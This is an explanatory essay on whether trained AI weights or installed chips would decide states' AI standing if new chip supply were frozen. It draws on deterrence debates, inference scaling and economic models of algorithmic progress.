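# Whether trained weights or installed chips decide AI position when chip supply is frozen

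## What weights and chips do, and what a frozen chip supply would mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system needs a trained model, which is a computer file, and specialised chips to run it. The file costs almost nothing to copy. The chips come from a few factories, most of them in Taiwan, and a war or blockade there could stop nearly all new supply. Each state would then have to rely on the chips it had already installed, and a state that lost its largest data centres to bombing or sabotage could not buy replacements. Whether such a loss would decide which state leads in AI depends on how much the surviving files are worth without the chips.

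### Training, weights and inference

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers called weights, or parameters, and calculates a probability for each token (a fragment of a word) that might come next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. During training, a program compares the model's prediction of the next token in a passage with the actual token, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts all the weights a little in the better direction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later stages of training adjust the weights in the same way but score something else, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

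Inference means running the finished weights on a task, such as answering a question or repairing software. It does not change the weights, so any number of machines can run the same file at once, and a copy performs exactly as well as the original. A state that stores one copy on a drive has kept the whole product of a training run.

### The file, the server and the cluster

The size of the file follows from the number of weights and the space each one takes up:

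file size = number of weights × bytes per weight

One trillion weights at one byte each take up 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte. A portable drive can hold that much, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in a little over two hours (8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds).

Real models are roughly this size. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI computing) places it six to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking and other cyber tasks. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists it at about 753 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the file takes up 704 gigabytes, according to *GLM-5.3-W4A8*, the download page for a compressed version. The compressed version stores most weights in half a byte each and takes up 372 gigabytes,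 with no measurable drop in accuracy on the two checks the page reports. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has a larger open-weight model, V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide to running the model, describes a mix of half-byte and one-byte storage, which puts the file below 1.6 terabytes.

One copy of GLM-5.3 runs on a single server of eight Nvidia H20 chips, which together have about 1,128 gigabytes of memory. The weights take up 704 gigabytes, and most of the rest is working memory for the text in progress, enough for about 608,000 tokens. vLLM's *GLM 5.3* also describes running the model on a single server of eight newer B200 chips, although a version with two bytes per weight needs several servers.

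Training takes a cluster, a large group of chips networked together in a data centre. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a one-trillion-weight model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, enough to fill 6,250 eight-chip servers. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the technical plausibility of that claim as an open question, so it is safer to check the scale by arithmetic. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations for each active weight and each token. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its weights on any one token, and its developers trained it on at least 32 trillion tokens, which gives

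6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (32 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second. At a sustained third of that peak, eight H100s would take about 56 years to finish the run, and 10,000 would take about 16 days. A single eight-chip server is therefore more than 200 times too small to finish such a run within three months. These figures leave out the experiments that come before a final run.

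### Why the supply of chips could stop

Nobody can copy a chip the way a computer copies a file. An AI chip joins a logic die, which does the arithmetic, to stacks of high-bandwidth memory through a thin layer of silicon. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates the logic and assembles the package, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. A finished chip needs all of these parts, so memory from Korea is of little use for AI if no one can package it.

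Most of TSMC's advanced production is in Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, wrote that virtually all of the leading AI chips came from the island. TSMC had by then begun making suitable chips in Arizona, but they had to go back to Taiwan for packaging before American customers could use them. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought meaningful US independence was unlikely before 2030. They also thought that, because export controls deny China the best Taiwanese chips, Beijing might see an attack as a way to level the AI race, and that this opportunity would shrink as American factories matured. They still expected politics to weigh far more than AI in any Chinese decision about Taiwan.

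Capturing the factories would probably not help China. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, argued in the early 2020s that China could not keep them running without inputs from the United States and its allies, especially lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* adds that fighting would probably destroy much of the plant, that TSMC's engineers would be unlikely to cooperate, and that the main effect would probably be that everyone loses Taiwanese production.

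The chip supply is frozen when almost no new advanced AI chips reach anyone. The installed stock (all the working AI chips a state or company has) can then only shrink, as chips fail or enemies destroy them. Neither of the industry's past disruptions froze the supply in this way.

Shortages have slowed growth in the chip supply but haven't stopped it. The tightest constraint was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, then memory later in 2025. Over the same two years, the four leading US chip designers increased their spending on components from $22 billion to $52 billion.

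Smugglers evade export bans, and governments revise them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. H100-equivalents measure a chip's peak eight-bit speed relative to an H100's, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. In January 2026 the United States also began licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this change could allow exports of up to one million chips. Evidence from Chinese laboratories under export controls therefore reflects a milder restriction than a freeze.

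A real freeze would also affect countries somewhat unevenly. China makes some AI chips at home, and the Taiwan essay predicts that a war would disrupt that production less. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. That is very little compared with the world's stock, but China's own stock is much smaller, so domestic production could offset some losses of a kind the United States could not replace. However, Epoch AI finds China's economy as a whole 2.7 times as exposed as that of the United States to shocks in the supply of semiconductors of every kind.

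### The installed stock in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains the gap by noting that delivered chips can take time to install. Some states would therefore still have uninstalled chips when a freeze began, and the stock of working chips could grow for some months before declining.

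In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If the total grows at the same pace, it will be about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. At that pace, about three fifths of the world's computing power is always less than a year old, so the stock would be young when a freeze began. Even if no one attacked a data centre, any state whose stock stayed level for two years would end up with about a sixth of the computing power that the earlier trend would have given it.

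The stock of AI chips is concentrated in a few countries and companies. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports, from customs records and production data, that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which counts chips by owner at the end of 2025 and excludes smuggled ones, puts Chinese companies' share at a little over 5%. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world total at that date.

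It is also concentrated at the largest sites, though less so. The table lists them by the electrical power available to their computing hardware, from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

| Site | Power in November 2026 | Planned power |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
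| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 824 MW | not among the five largest plans |

The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. These estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Epoch AI (2026) expects Colossus 2 at full size to hold 1.8 million H100-equivalents and to have cost $58 billion, whereas a model's trained weights fit on a portable drive. At that size, Colossus 2 would still hold less than 4% of the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents that the trend implies for the end of 2026.

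That spread limits what a few strikes could do. In September 2026 the 86 sites covered by Epoch AI's *AI data centers* held an estimated 44% of global AI computing power, so losing all of them would leave more than half of it intact. The biggest Chinese sites are far smaller than the biggest American ones. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

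### Three senses of AI position

A state's AI position is its standing relative to its rivals in the quality of its best model, the amount of AI work it can run, and the rate at which its models improve. Losing chips affects these three differently. Suppose a state has one million chips, each at least as fast as an H100 and with enough memory for a server of eight to run GLM-5.3. An attack destroys 99% of them, leaving the state with 10,000 chips and a copy of its weights.

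The quality of the state's best model hardly changes, because one server is enough to run it and the state has 1,250. But the same weights give better answers with more computation per problem. DeepSeek V4, for instance, offers three modes, from immediate replies to extended reasoning. A state with few chips can still get the best answer its model can give, but on fewer problems.

The amount of work falls by 99%. For jobs that may use GLM-5.3's full window of a million tokens, vLLM suggests starting with 32 at a time on each server. At that setting, the state drops from four million simultaneous jobs to 40,000, and extra copies of the weights file would not restore the lost capacity. The loss could be larger if the newest machines burned first. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so a count in H100-equivalents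 understates how much inference recent chips can do.

The rate of improvement is the hardest to judge. By the arithmetic above, 10,000 chips could repeat V4-Pro's final training run in 16 days, but only if none of them were needed for inference or research. OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final runs. A state short of chips would be tempted to cut this experimental compute, the computation used to test new methods, even though it is a source of better methods.

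Better methods can stand in for chips to some extent. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given amount of computation yields, and researchers use it to define effective compute:

effective compute = physical computation × algorithmic efficiency

A state that has lost 90% of its chips needs a tenfold rise in algorithmic efficiency to return to its former effective compute. But if its rival adopts the same methods, both sides' effective compute rises by the same factor, and the ratio between them remains what it was after the attack. Algorithmic progress closes the gap only if the weaker side improves faster, though the gap may stop mattering once both sides have passed some level of capability.

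The view that clusters decide the outcome starts from that ratio. It is also why proposals such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the idea that states deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, treat data centres as targets. A freeze strengthens this view because lost clusters could not be rebuilt. There are three replies. First, the weights survive, so a state that loses its clusters keeps its best model, though it has fewer chips to run it on. Second, a rival with few chips may acquire a model it could not have trained from scratch, either by stealing the weights or by training its own model on the outputs of a better one (distillation). This can narrow a lead in quality, but the rival still needs chips to run the model. Third, algorithms improve, so the remaining chips do more each year. How much this helps depends on how fast algorithms can keep improving when chips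 for experiments are scarce.

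## The argument from principle: what surviving weights are worth without chips

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known case that data centres are strategic targets. They expect that a state close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would alarm its rivals enough for them to sabotage the project before completion. Since each side could do this to the other, neither could safely rush for dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

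When chip supply is frozen, the MAIM premise that matters is that an attack on a rival's clusters would lower the rival's standing and keep it low. Much of the debate about MAIM concerns the broader questions of whether threats of such attacks would deter anyone and where states should draw red lines.

### Why clusters look decisive

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state's power to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. A state with enough chips could run 10,000 copies of it. Even if the copies together made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They call this fully automated research an intelligence recursion. A state that kept the weights but lost its chips could run few such researchers.

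Clusters are also hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of attacks that starts with espionage, then rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on cooling or power, and missile strikes to wider hostilities. They argue that no one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. They think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary, because hackers and insiders could do enough damage.

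But the plan targets a model that does not exist yet, so a victim attacked before training ends has no finished weights. After training, destroying the cluster leaves the model intact and removes only the means of running and improving it. Hendrycks and colleagues also want attackers to spare data centres that only serve consumers. During a freeze, a state that had lost its training cluster could use the chips in those data centres for a new training run, so an attacker that wanted a lasting effect would have reason to hit them too.

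### Whether the damage would last

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would work, because a state can rebuild destroyed data centres, move training to other sites, spread it across several locations or put it underground. In *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, an AI safety group), David Abecassis adds that developers watch a training run closely and can go back to the last saved version if someone corrupts it. He also doubts that an attacker could reach enough of the hardware. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. AI chips are spread across different companies and designs, and operators who noticed an attack could cut the power. He concludes that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it.

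*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the related objection that better hardware and algorithms would keep eroding any such regime, so it could only be temporary.

A frozen chip supply weakens some of these objections more than others. The chips themselves can no longer be rebuilt, and better hardware stops arriving. A training run can still be moved, but only by taking chips from other work. The saved versions survive as files, and better algorithms still help. Reaching enough hardware also remains a problem, since the 86 sites that Epoch AI tracks hold less than half of the world's AI computing power.

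Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stressing how exposed the hardware is. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of it, in buildings so large and hot that a state cannot easily put them underground. They also think powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years, which would amount to a freeze imposed as a tactic.

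Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a delay may be enough. Wildeford and Delaney had argued that a sudden gap in power looked unlikely because China was only about six months behind the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state with automated AI research could turn a small head start into a very large lead in capability. If they are right, losing a few months at that stage could matter more than losing a year earlier on. If automated research speeds up only gradually, the victim has time to recover, and the same delay does it much less harm.

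Nobody has observed such a contest, so these are judgements. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates a chance of about 25% that MAIM threats or attacks will slow AI development by at least six months, which he gets by multiplying three of his own estimates (70%, 60% and 60%). He adds that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if fighting over Taiwan had already begun. Such fighting is also the situation most likely to freeze the supply of chips.

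### A stolen model on too few chips

A state can also improve its position by stealing its rival's model. Wildeford and Delaney thought that China very likely could steal American weights if it wanted to, and that this might keep it competitive even if its own industry fell behind. For MAIM, Delaney inferred that a state that expects to follow closely behind the leader, by theft or otherwise, has less reason to bomb anything. But he added that too little compute may leave China uncompetitive "even with the same models".

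Hendrycks and colleagues place the theft of weights on their ladder of attacks, beside covert interference with training runs. One reason, given by a reader commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, is that theft narrows the capability gap between the two states. But theft improves the thief's best model without reducing the victim's capacity. Bombing cuts that capacity but doesn't affect the victim's best model, so a weak state that wanted to draw level in both would have to steal weights and bomb.

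RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from an American think tank, argues for the importance of capacity by comparing AI to manufacturing. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make that product in large numbers or try out many new ones. Similarly, China could concentrate enough chips on one training run to match American models, but the United States could run far more of the resulting "virtual employees". The commentary puts the American advantage at roughly ten to one, though its own chart, which gives the United States 77% of capacity and China 12%, implies a little over six to one.

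*Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, extends this argument to theft. In its scenario, China steals both finished weights and algorithmic secrets from American companies, yet stays three to six months behind through 2028 because it has less compute. The forecasters chose this outcome, so it isn't evidence that theft would fail to close the gap, but the scenario's chip figures can be used to compare the effect of a strike with that of concentrating chips. The United States has 75% of the world's advanced chips and China has 15%, which puts China at a disadvantage of five to one. China reduces this to between 1.5 and 2 to one by putting most of its chips into one national project, which has 10% of the world total, while the leading American company has 15 to 20%. If an attack then destroyed 90% of the Chinese project's chips, the disadvantage would grow to between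 15 and 20 to one.

### Ability that comes from inference

The same weights give better answers with more inference computation per problem, as with DeepSeek V4's reasoning modes. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argued that the more of a model's ability comes from this extra computation, the less its weights are worth on their own.

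He offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two sources of ability. It counts in orders of magnitude, so that one order is a factor of ten and two orders are a factor of 100:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The 0.7 comes from studies in which multiplying inference by ten often improved performance as much as multiplying pre-training by three to ten. If a model pre-trained with 10²⁴ operations is given 10,000 times the usual inference, the formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model should perform about as well as one pre-trained with nearly 10²⁷ operations and given the usual inference.

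The rule also shows what a state gives up when it loses chips. Suppose an attack destroys 90% of them and the state keeps running the same number of jobs. Each job then gets a tenth of the inference, a loss of 0.7 effective orders, and the model performs like one with about a fifth of the pre-training. The state can avoid this loss of quality by running only a tenth as many jobs. It can also give 100 times the usual inference to each of a very small number of hard problems. That adds 1.4 effective orders, equivalent to about 25 times as much pre-training, but only on those problems.

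To see what this does to the value of stolen weights, consider the essay's formula for the total computation that a model uses over its life. Leaving aside the later stages of training, it is roughly

total = (weights × training tokens) + (answers × weights × tokens per answer)

The thief avoids only the first part, the compute for training. Forethought gives typical figures for a model like GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023: 10¹² weights, 10¹³ training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. If a state wants a billion answers, training takes 10²⁵ and answering takes 10²⁴, so theft saves about nine tenths of the total. If each answer needs 100 times as many tokens, answering takes 10²⁶ and theft saves only about a tenth. Including the constant factors that the formula leaves out would raise that tenth to nearly a quarter, but the thief would still have to supply most of the compute.

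*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a blog post from the same period, concludes that the country with the most chips and electricity for inference might still outcompete a state that has stolen a leading model.

Ord softened the claim in October 2025 in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, which says that greater reliance on inference would "somewhat reduce" the value of securing weights (Ord, 2025). The report notes that gains from extra inference often level off after a few orders of magnitude. It also makes an exception for thieves who need high performance on only a few tasks. They do not need to spend much on inference and can push a mediocre model further than before, so more models become worth stealing.

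Inference can also make weights more valuable. A developer can use long reasoning to produce good answers, then train the next model on them so that it reaches similar answers with less reasoning. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, improved in this way. It played against itself using a search through possible moves, its developers trained the network to predict the results of that search, and the cycle repeated. After 40 days the program was rated 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. The final network was rated 3,055 without search, about the level of a professional.

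A commenter on the blog post expected language models to follow the same path, with the problems each model solves becoming training data for the next. A state that had completed this process would keep much of the benefit in its files even if it then lost the cluster. But AlphaGo Zero was more than 2,000 rating points weaker without search than with it. Continuing the process would also require many chips, because producing the answers takes most of the computation. Ord noted in October 2025 that no laboratory was yet known to have made repeated cycles of this process work for language models.

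### Two states and one strike

A small example helps separate quality from quantity. State A has 100 units of chips and State B has 30. Each unit runs 1,000 copies of a model, so A can run 100,000 copies and B 30,000. A strike then destroys 90% of B's chips, and neither side can buy more.

| Situation | Copies A can run | Copies B can run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the strike | 100,000 | 30,000 | about 3 to 1 |
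| After the strike | 100,000 | 3,000 | about 33 to 1 |
| After the strike, with identical weights | 100,000 | 3,000 | about 33 to 1 |
| After the strike, with a threefold software gain for both | 300,000 | 9,000 | about 33 to 1 |
| After the strike, with a tenfold software gain for B alone | 100,000 | 30,000 | about 3 to 1 |

B keeps its best model and loses nine tenths of the work it could do.

If both states have identical weights, whether through theft or because someone published the model, their models are equal in quality. Each state can still run only as many copies as its chips allow, so the gap in copies is as wide as before. A successful theft therefore makes chips more important to the contest, because they are the only remaining difference between the two states.

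The threefold gain applies to both sides, so it does not change the ratio between them, but B is still better off in absolute terms. If a military task needs 5,000 copies, B could not do it right after the strike but can after the gain, regardless of A's 300,000 copies.

The old ratio is restored only if B alone gets the tenfold gain, which is the hardest case to bring about. B would have to find the improvement with fewer chips for experiments and then keep A from learning it. AI Futures Project argues that a large gap in algorithms is hard to sustain because companies and countries constantly pick up each other's methods by reading published papers, hiring researchers and using each other's models. If A adopted the same improvement, the ratio would return to 33 to 1.

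The improvement would also have to reduce the computing power needed for inference, since only that would restore the number of copies B can run. A method that cuts the computing power needed for training by nine tenths would help B build its next model, but would not let it run one more copy of the model it has. By Epoch AI's figures, the agent work each unit of computing power can do rose about 1.8-fold in a year. A freeze would end whatever part of that gain came from newer chips.

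### Gains that both sides share

Training follows the same logic, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out in a simple model. They write the performance *p* that a developer can reach with a computing budget *b* as

p = f(b)

where *f* stands for algorithmic efficiency. When methods improve, the whole curve rises, which has two effects. A level of performance that once needed a large budget comes within reach of a small one, which they call the access effect. At the same time the large budget reaches a new level, which they call the performance effect. If everyone has the same methods and more computation always helps, the developer with the larger budget stays ahead however far the curve rises.

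Better methods will therefore eventually let B train a model as good as A's current one, even on 3 units, but by then A will probably have a better one. This analysis was built for a market in which developers can also buy cheaper and faster hardware every year. A freeze removes that source of improvement for both sides, so all further gains have to come from algorithms.

Pilz and colleagues name several conditions under which a larger budget stops mattering, or matters more. One is a ceiling on useful performance. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that a bigger budget barely improved them. If a military task has such a ceiling, B can catch up while A's extra chips add nothing to quality. A can still run more copies, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that a leader near a ceiling could use the extra copies for defence.

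Direct contests have the opposite effect. When one side can win only by beating the other, as in financial trading or a lawsuit, a slight performance advantage can bring most of the reward. Some capabilities also appear only once a model passes a certain level, and the state with the larger budget will usually reach that level first and be the only one with those capabilities for a while.

The assumption that everyone has the same methods is also doubtful. OpenAI published the design and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 and almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expected this secrecy to help the large developers, since they employ the most researchers. A freeze would not obviously change that, although a state that had lost most of its chips would have an unusually strong motive to look for methods that need less compute.

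### How many copies a task needs

The 33 to 1 ratio matters only if the extra copies have something useful to do. Finding software flaws is the clearest example of a task for which a few copies may be enough. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD. The search took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000, and the run that found the flaw cost less than $50. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that turning a known flaw in Linux into a working attack took less than a day and less than $2,000 of inference.

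B's remaining 3,000 copies could do that search three times over at once. Suppose that each run has one chance in 1,000 of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ

With 30,000 runs, B is practically certain to succeed. With 3,000, its chance is still 95%, so losing nine tenths of its chips in the strike barely changed its prospects.

For a flaw ten times harder to find, B's chance of success in one round of runs falls from 95% before the strike to 26% after it, while A, with 100,000 copies, is almost sure to succeed. B can still get back to 95% by running ten rounds. The chip shortage therefore delays B, and whether the delay matters depends on whether A is looking for the same flaw in order to repair it.

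Tests of attack-writing also show how much model quality can matter. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, a set of known Firefox crashes and asked them to turn each one into a working attack, with some of the browser's normal protections removed. According to Help Net Security, Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 trials and Opus 4.6 in two. If B had the newer model and A only the older one, and every copy made one attempt at the same success rates, B's 3,000 copies would produce about 2,170 successes and A's 100,000 copies about 800. On this task, one generation of model quality outweighs a 33-to-1 advantage in chips, but only if A doesn't have the same weights.

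For work spread across a whole economy, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from autumn 2025, estimated how much human labour OpenAI's chips could replace on tasks its models could already do. OpenAI used roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, which together with usage figures suggested about 19 trillion tokens a day. The paper used two methods to estimate how many tokens a model needs to do a person's work for a day. The first, based on the speed of human thought, gives about 240,000. The second uses software tasks that take people an hour, on which GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens, or 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. Combining the two methods gives a central estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

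The range is very wide, but the number of workers is proportional to the number of chips. If OpenAI lost 90% of its inference chips, the central estimate would fall from 7 million to 700,000, and no arrangement of the surviving copies would recover the lost work. A state in that position would get less done in logistics, drug discovery or routine programming across the country, even with an excellent model.

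It is less clear whether weights or chips matter more for AI research. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the leading laboratories at around 10,000, many of whom are not researchers. Even 700,000 digital workers would be 70 times as many, so a state that kept its weights but lost most of its chips might still have more AI researchers than it could use. But these researchers would have to share the remaining chips with their experiments. In a scenario modelled by the AI Futures Project, a thousandfold increase in top-level researchers with no increase in compute makes progress only 25 times faster.

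## Economic models of software progress on a fixed stock of chips

A freeze would stop the growth in computing power that has accompanied nearly all recent progress in AI, but methods for training and running models could still improve. Economists have long used a simple equation to relate research effort to progress, and several groups have applied it to AI. It gives a rough estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency would rise if nobody could buy more chips, and how much more slowly it would rise in a state that had also lost most of its chips.

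### The ideas-production equation

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a version that the economist Charles Jones developed in 1995:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, *E* is experimental compute, and dA/dt is the speed at which *A* rises. The constant *k* only sets the units.

The exponent λ describes how much more progress a lab makes by running more experiments. If λ is 1, doubling experimental compute doubles progress. If λ is 0.5, a lab needs four times the compute to double its progress.

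The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, k × E^λ ÷ A^β. When β is above zero, every improvement in *A* lowers that rate, and only more experimental compute can offset the decline.

The equation has no term for researchers. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments are the bottleneck to progress, and they acknowledge that this assumption rules out runaway progress driven by AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips.

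### From compute to time horizons

They use the equation to explain a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models on mostly software tasks doubled about every seven months. Spending on computation for research and training also grew at a steady rate.

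Whitfill and colleagues first assume that a model's horizon depends only on its effective training compute, *A* multiplied by the training compute *C*. Growth in the horizon is then

horizon growth = s × (growth of C + growth of A)

where *s* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective training compute rises by 1%.

Next they work out how fast *A* grows. If *E* rises at a steady rate, the proportional growth of *A* settles at the level where A^β rises exactly as fast as E^λ, which gives

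growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If labs also keep the split between training and experiments roughly constant, *C* and *E* both grow at the same rate as total research compute, so

horizon growth = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Since both growth rates were steady from 2019 to 2025, *s* must have been steady too. If *s* remains steady, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of horizons. With human researchers added as a second input, halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%.

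To test whether *s* is constant, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that differed in training compute but not in methods. They used two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes trained in much the same way. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. The theory predicts that the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope accounted for 90.6% of the variation across 30 data points.

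The line flattened somewhat at the top, perhaps partly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest models with too little data for their size. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 94.9%. Two families are a small sample, and Whitfill and colleagues do not treat the result as decisive.

The slope is about 0.45, so a tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8. A state that trained a new model from scratch on a tenth of the compute, with unchanged methods, would get about 35% of the horizon.

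They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute keeps growing, but more slowly from about 2028. A model with a one-month horizon would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If the model has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, delays would be longer, and even a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

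### When experimental compute stops growing

With no growth in compute, the proportional rule gives no growth in horizons at all. But that rule describes where growth settles in the long run. To see what happens on the way there, hold *E* constant in the original equation. Multiplying both sides by A^(β−1) leaves only constants on the right, and integrating over time gives

A(t) = (A₀^β + βkE^λ t)^(1/β)

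where A₀ is efficiency when the freeze begins. Efficiency keeps rising without limit, but by a smaller percentage each year.

Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If λ is 0.5, to take an illustrative value, β is about 0.53. Suppose efficiency was tripling every year when the freeze began, close to the 3.5-fold annual increase they infer from METR's data.

| Years after the freeze | Efficiency gain if compute had kept growing | Efficiency gain with constant compute |
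|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 2.4 times |
| 2 | 9 times | 4.3 times |
| 5 | 243 times | 13 times |

A freeze therefore does little harm to software progress in its first year and a great deal by its fifth.

Experimental compute and time appear in the formula only as the product E^λ × t, so a state that loses compute in a strike passes through the same levels of efficiency more slowly. With a tenth of its former experimental compute, it takes 3.2 times as long to reach any given level if λ = 0.5, and ten times as long if λ = 1.

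Suppose two equal states enter a freeze and one immediately loses 90% of its chips. After two years, the methods of the state that kept its chips are 4.3 times as efficient as at the start, and the other's are 1.8 times as efficient. If neither learns the other's methods, the 10 to 1 gap in chips becomes a gap of about 24 to 1 in effective compute. If methods spread freely, the gap stays at 10 to 1, so the state with more chips gains more from secrecy.

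### Retraining after a strike

To train a model equal to its present one in the same time as before, the state with a tenth of its chips needs a tenfold gain in efficiency. At threefold a year, that takes

ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

But the strike also cut its experiments. With λ = 0.5, research slows to 0.1^0.5, or about 32%, of its former pace, and the same gain takes about 6.6 years. Both figures assume that ideas do not get harder to find. With β at 0.53, as in the frozen formula, both times roughly double.

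| Years to a tenfold efficiency gain | Full experimental compute | A tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas stay equally easy to find | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| Ideas get harder to find | 4.1 | 12.9 |

The column for full experimental compute applies to a survivor that can copy its methods from an intact state. In this example, copying is worth four to nine years.

These values are illustrative, and the state could avoid such long waits, for example by training for longer. Even with no improvement in methods, a three-month run would take two and a half years on a tenth of the chips, so a state facing a 6.6-year wait would do better to start training immediately.

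A lab could also change how it divides its chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. A lab with that division could lose 90% of its research chips and still repeat its final runs on schedule, but only if it gave up all experiments.

Most importantly, the state can keep using its existing weights and refine them through the later stages of training without repeating the earlier ones. The table shows only how many years it would need to regain its old capacity to train new models from scratch.

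### AI researchers in place of experiments

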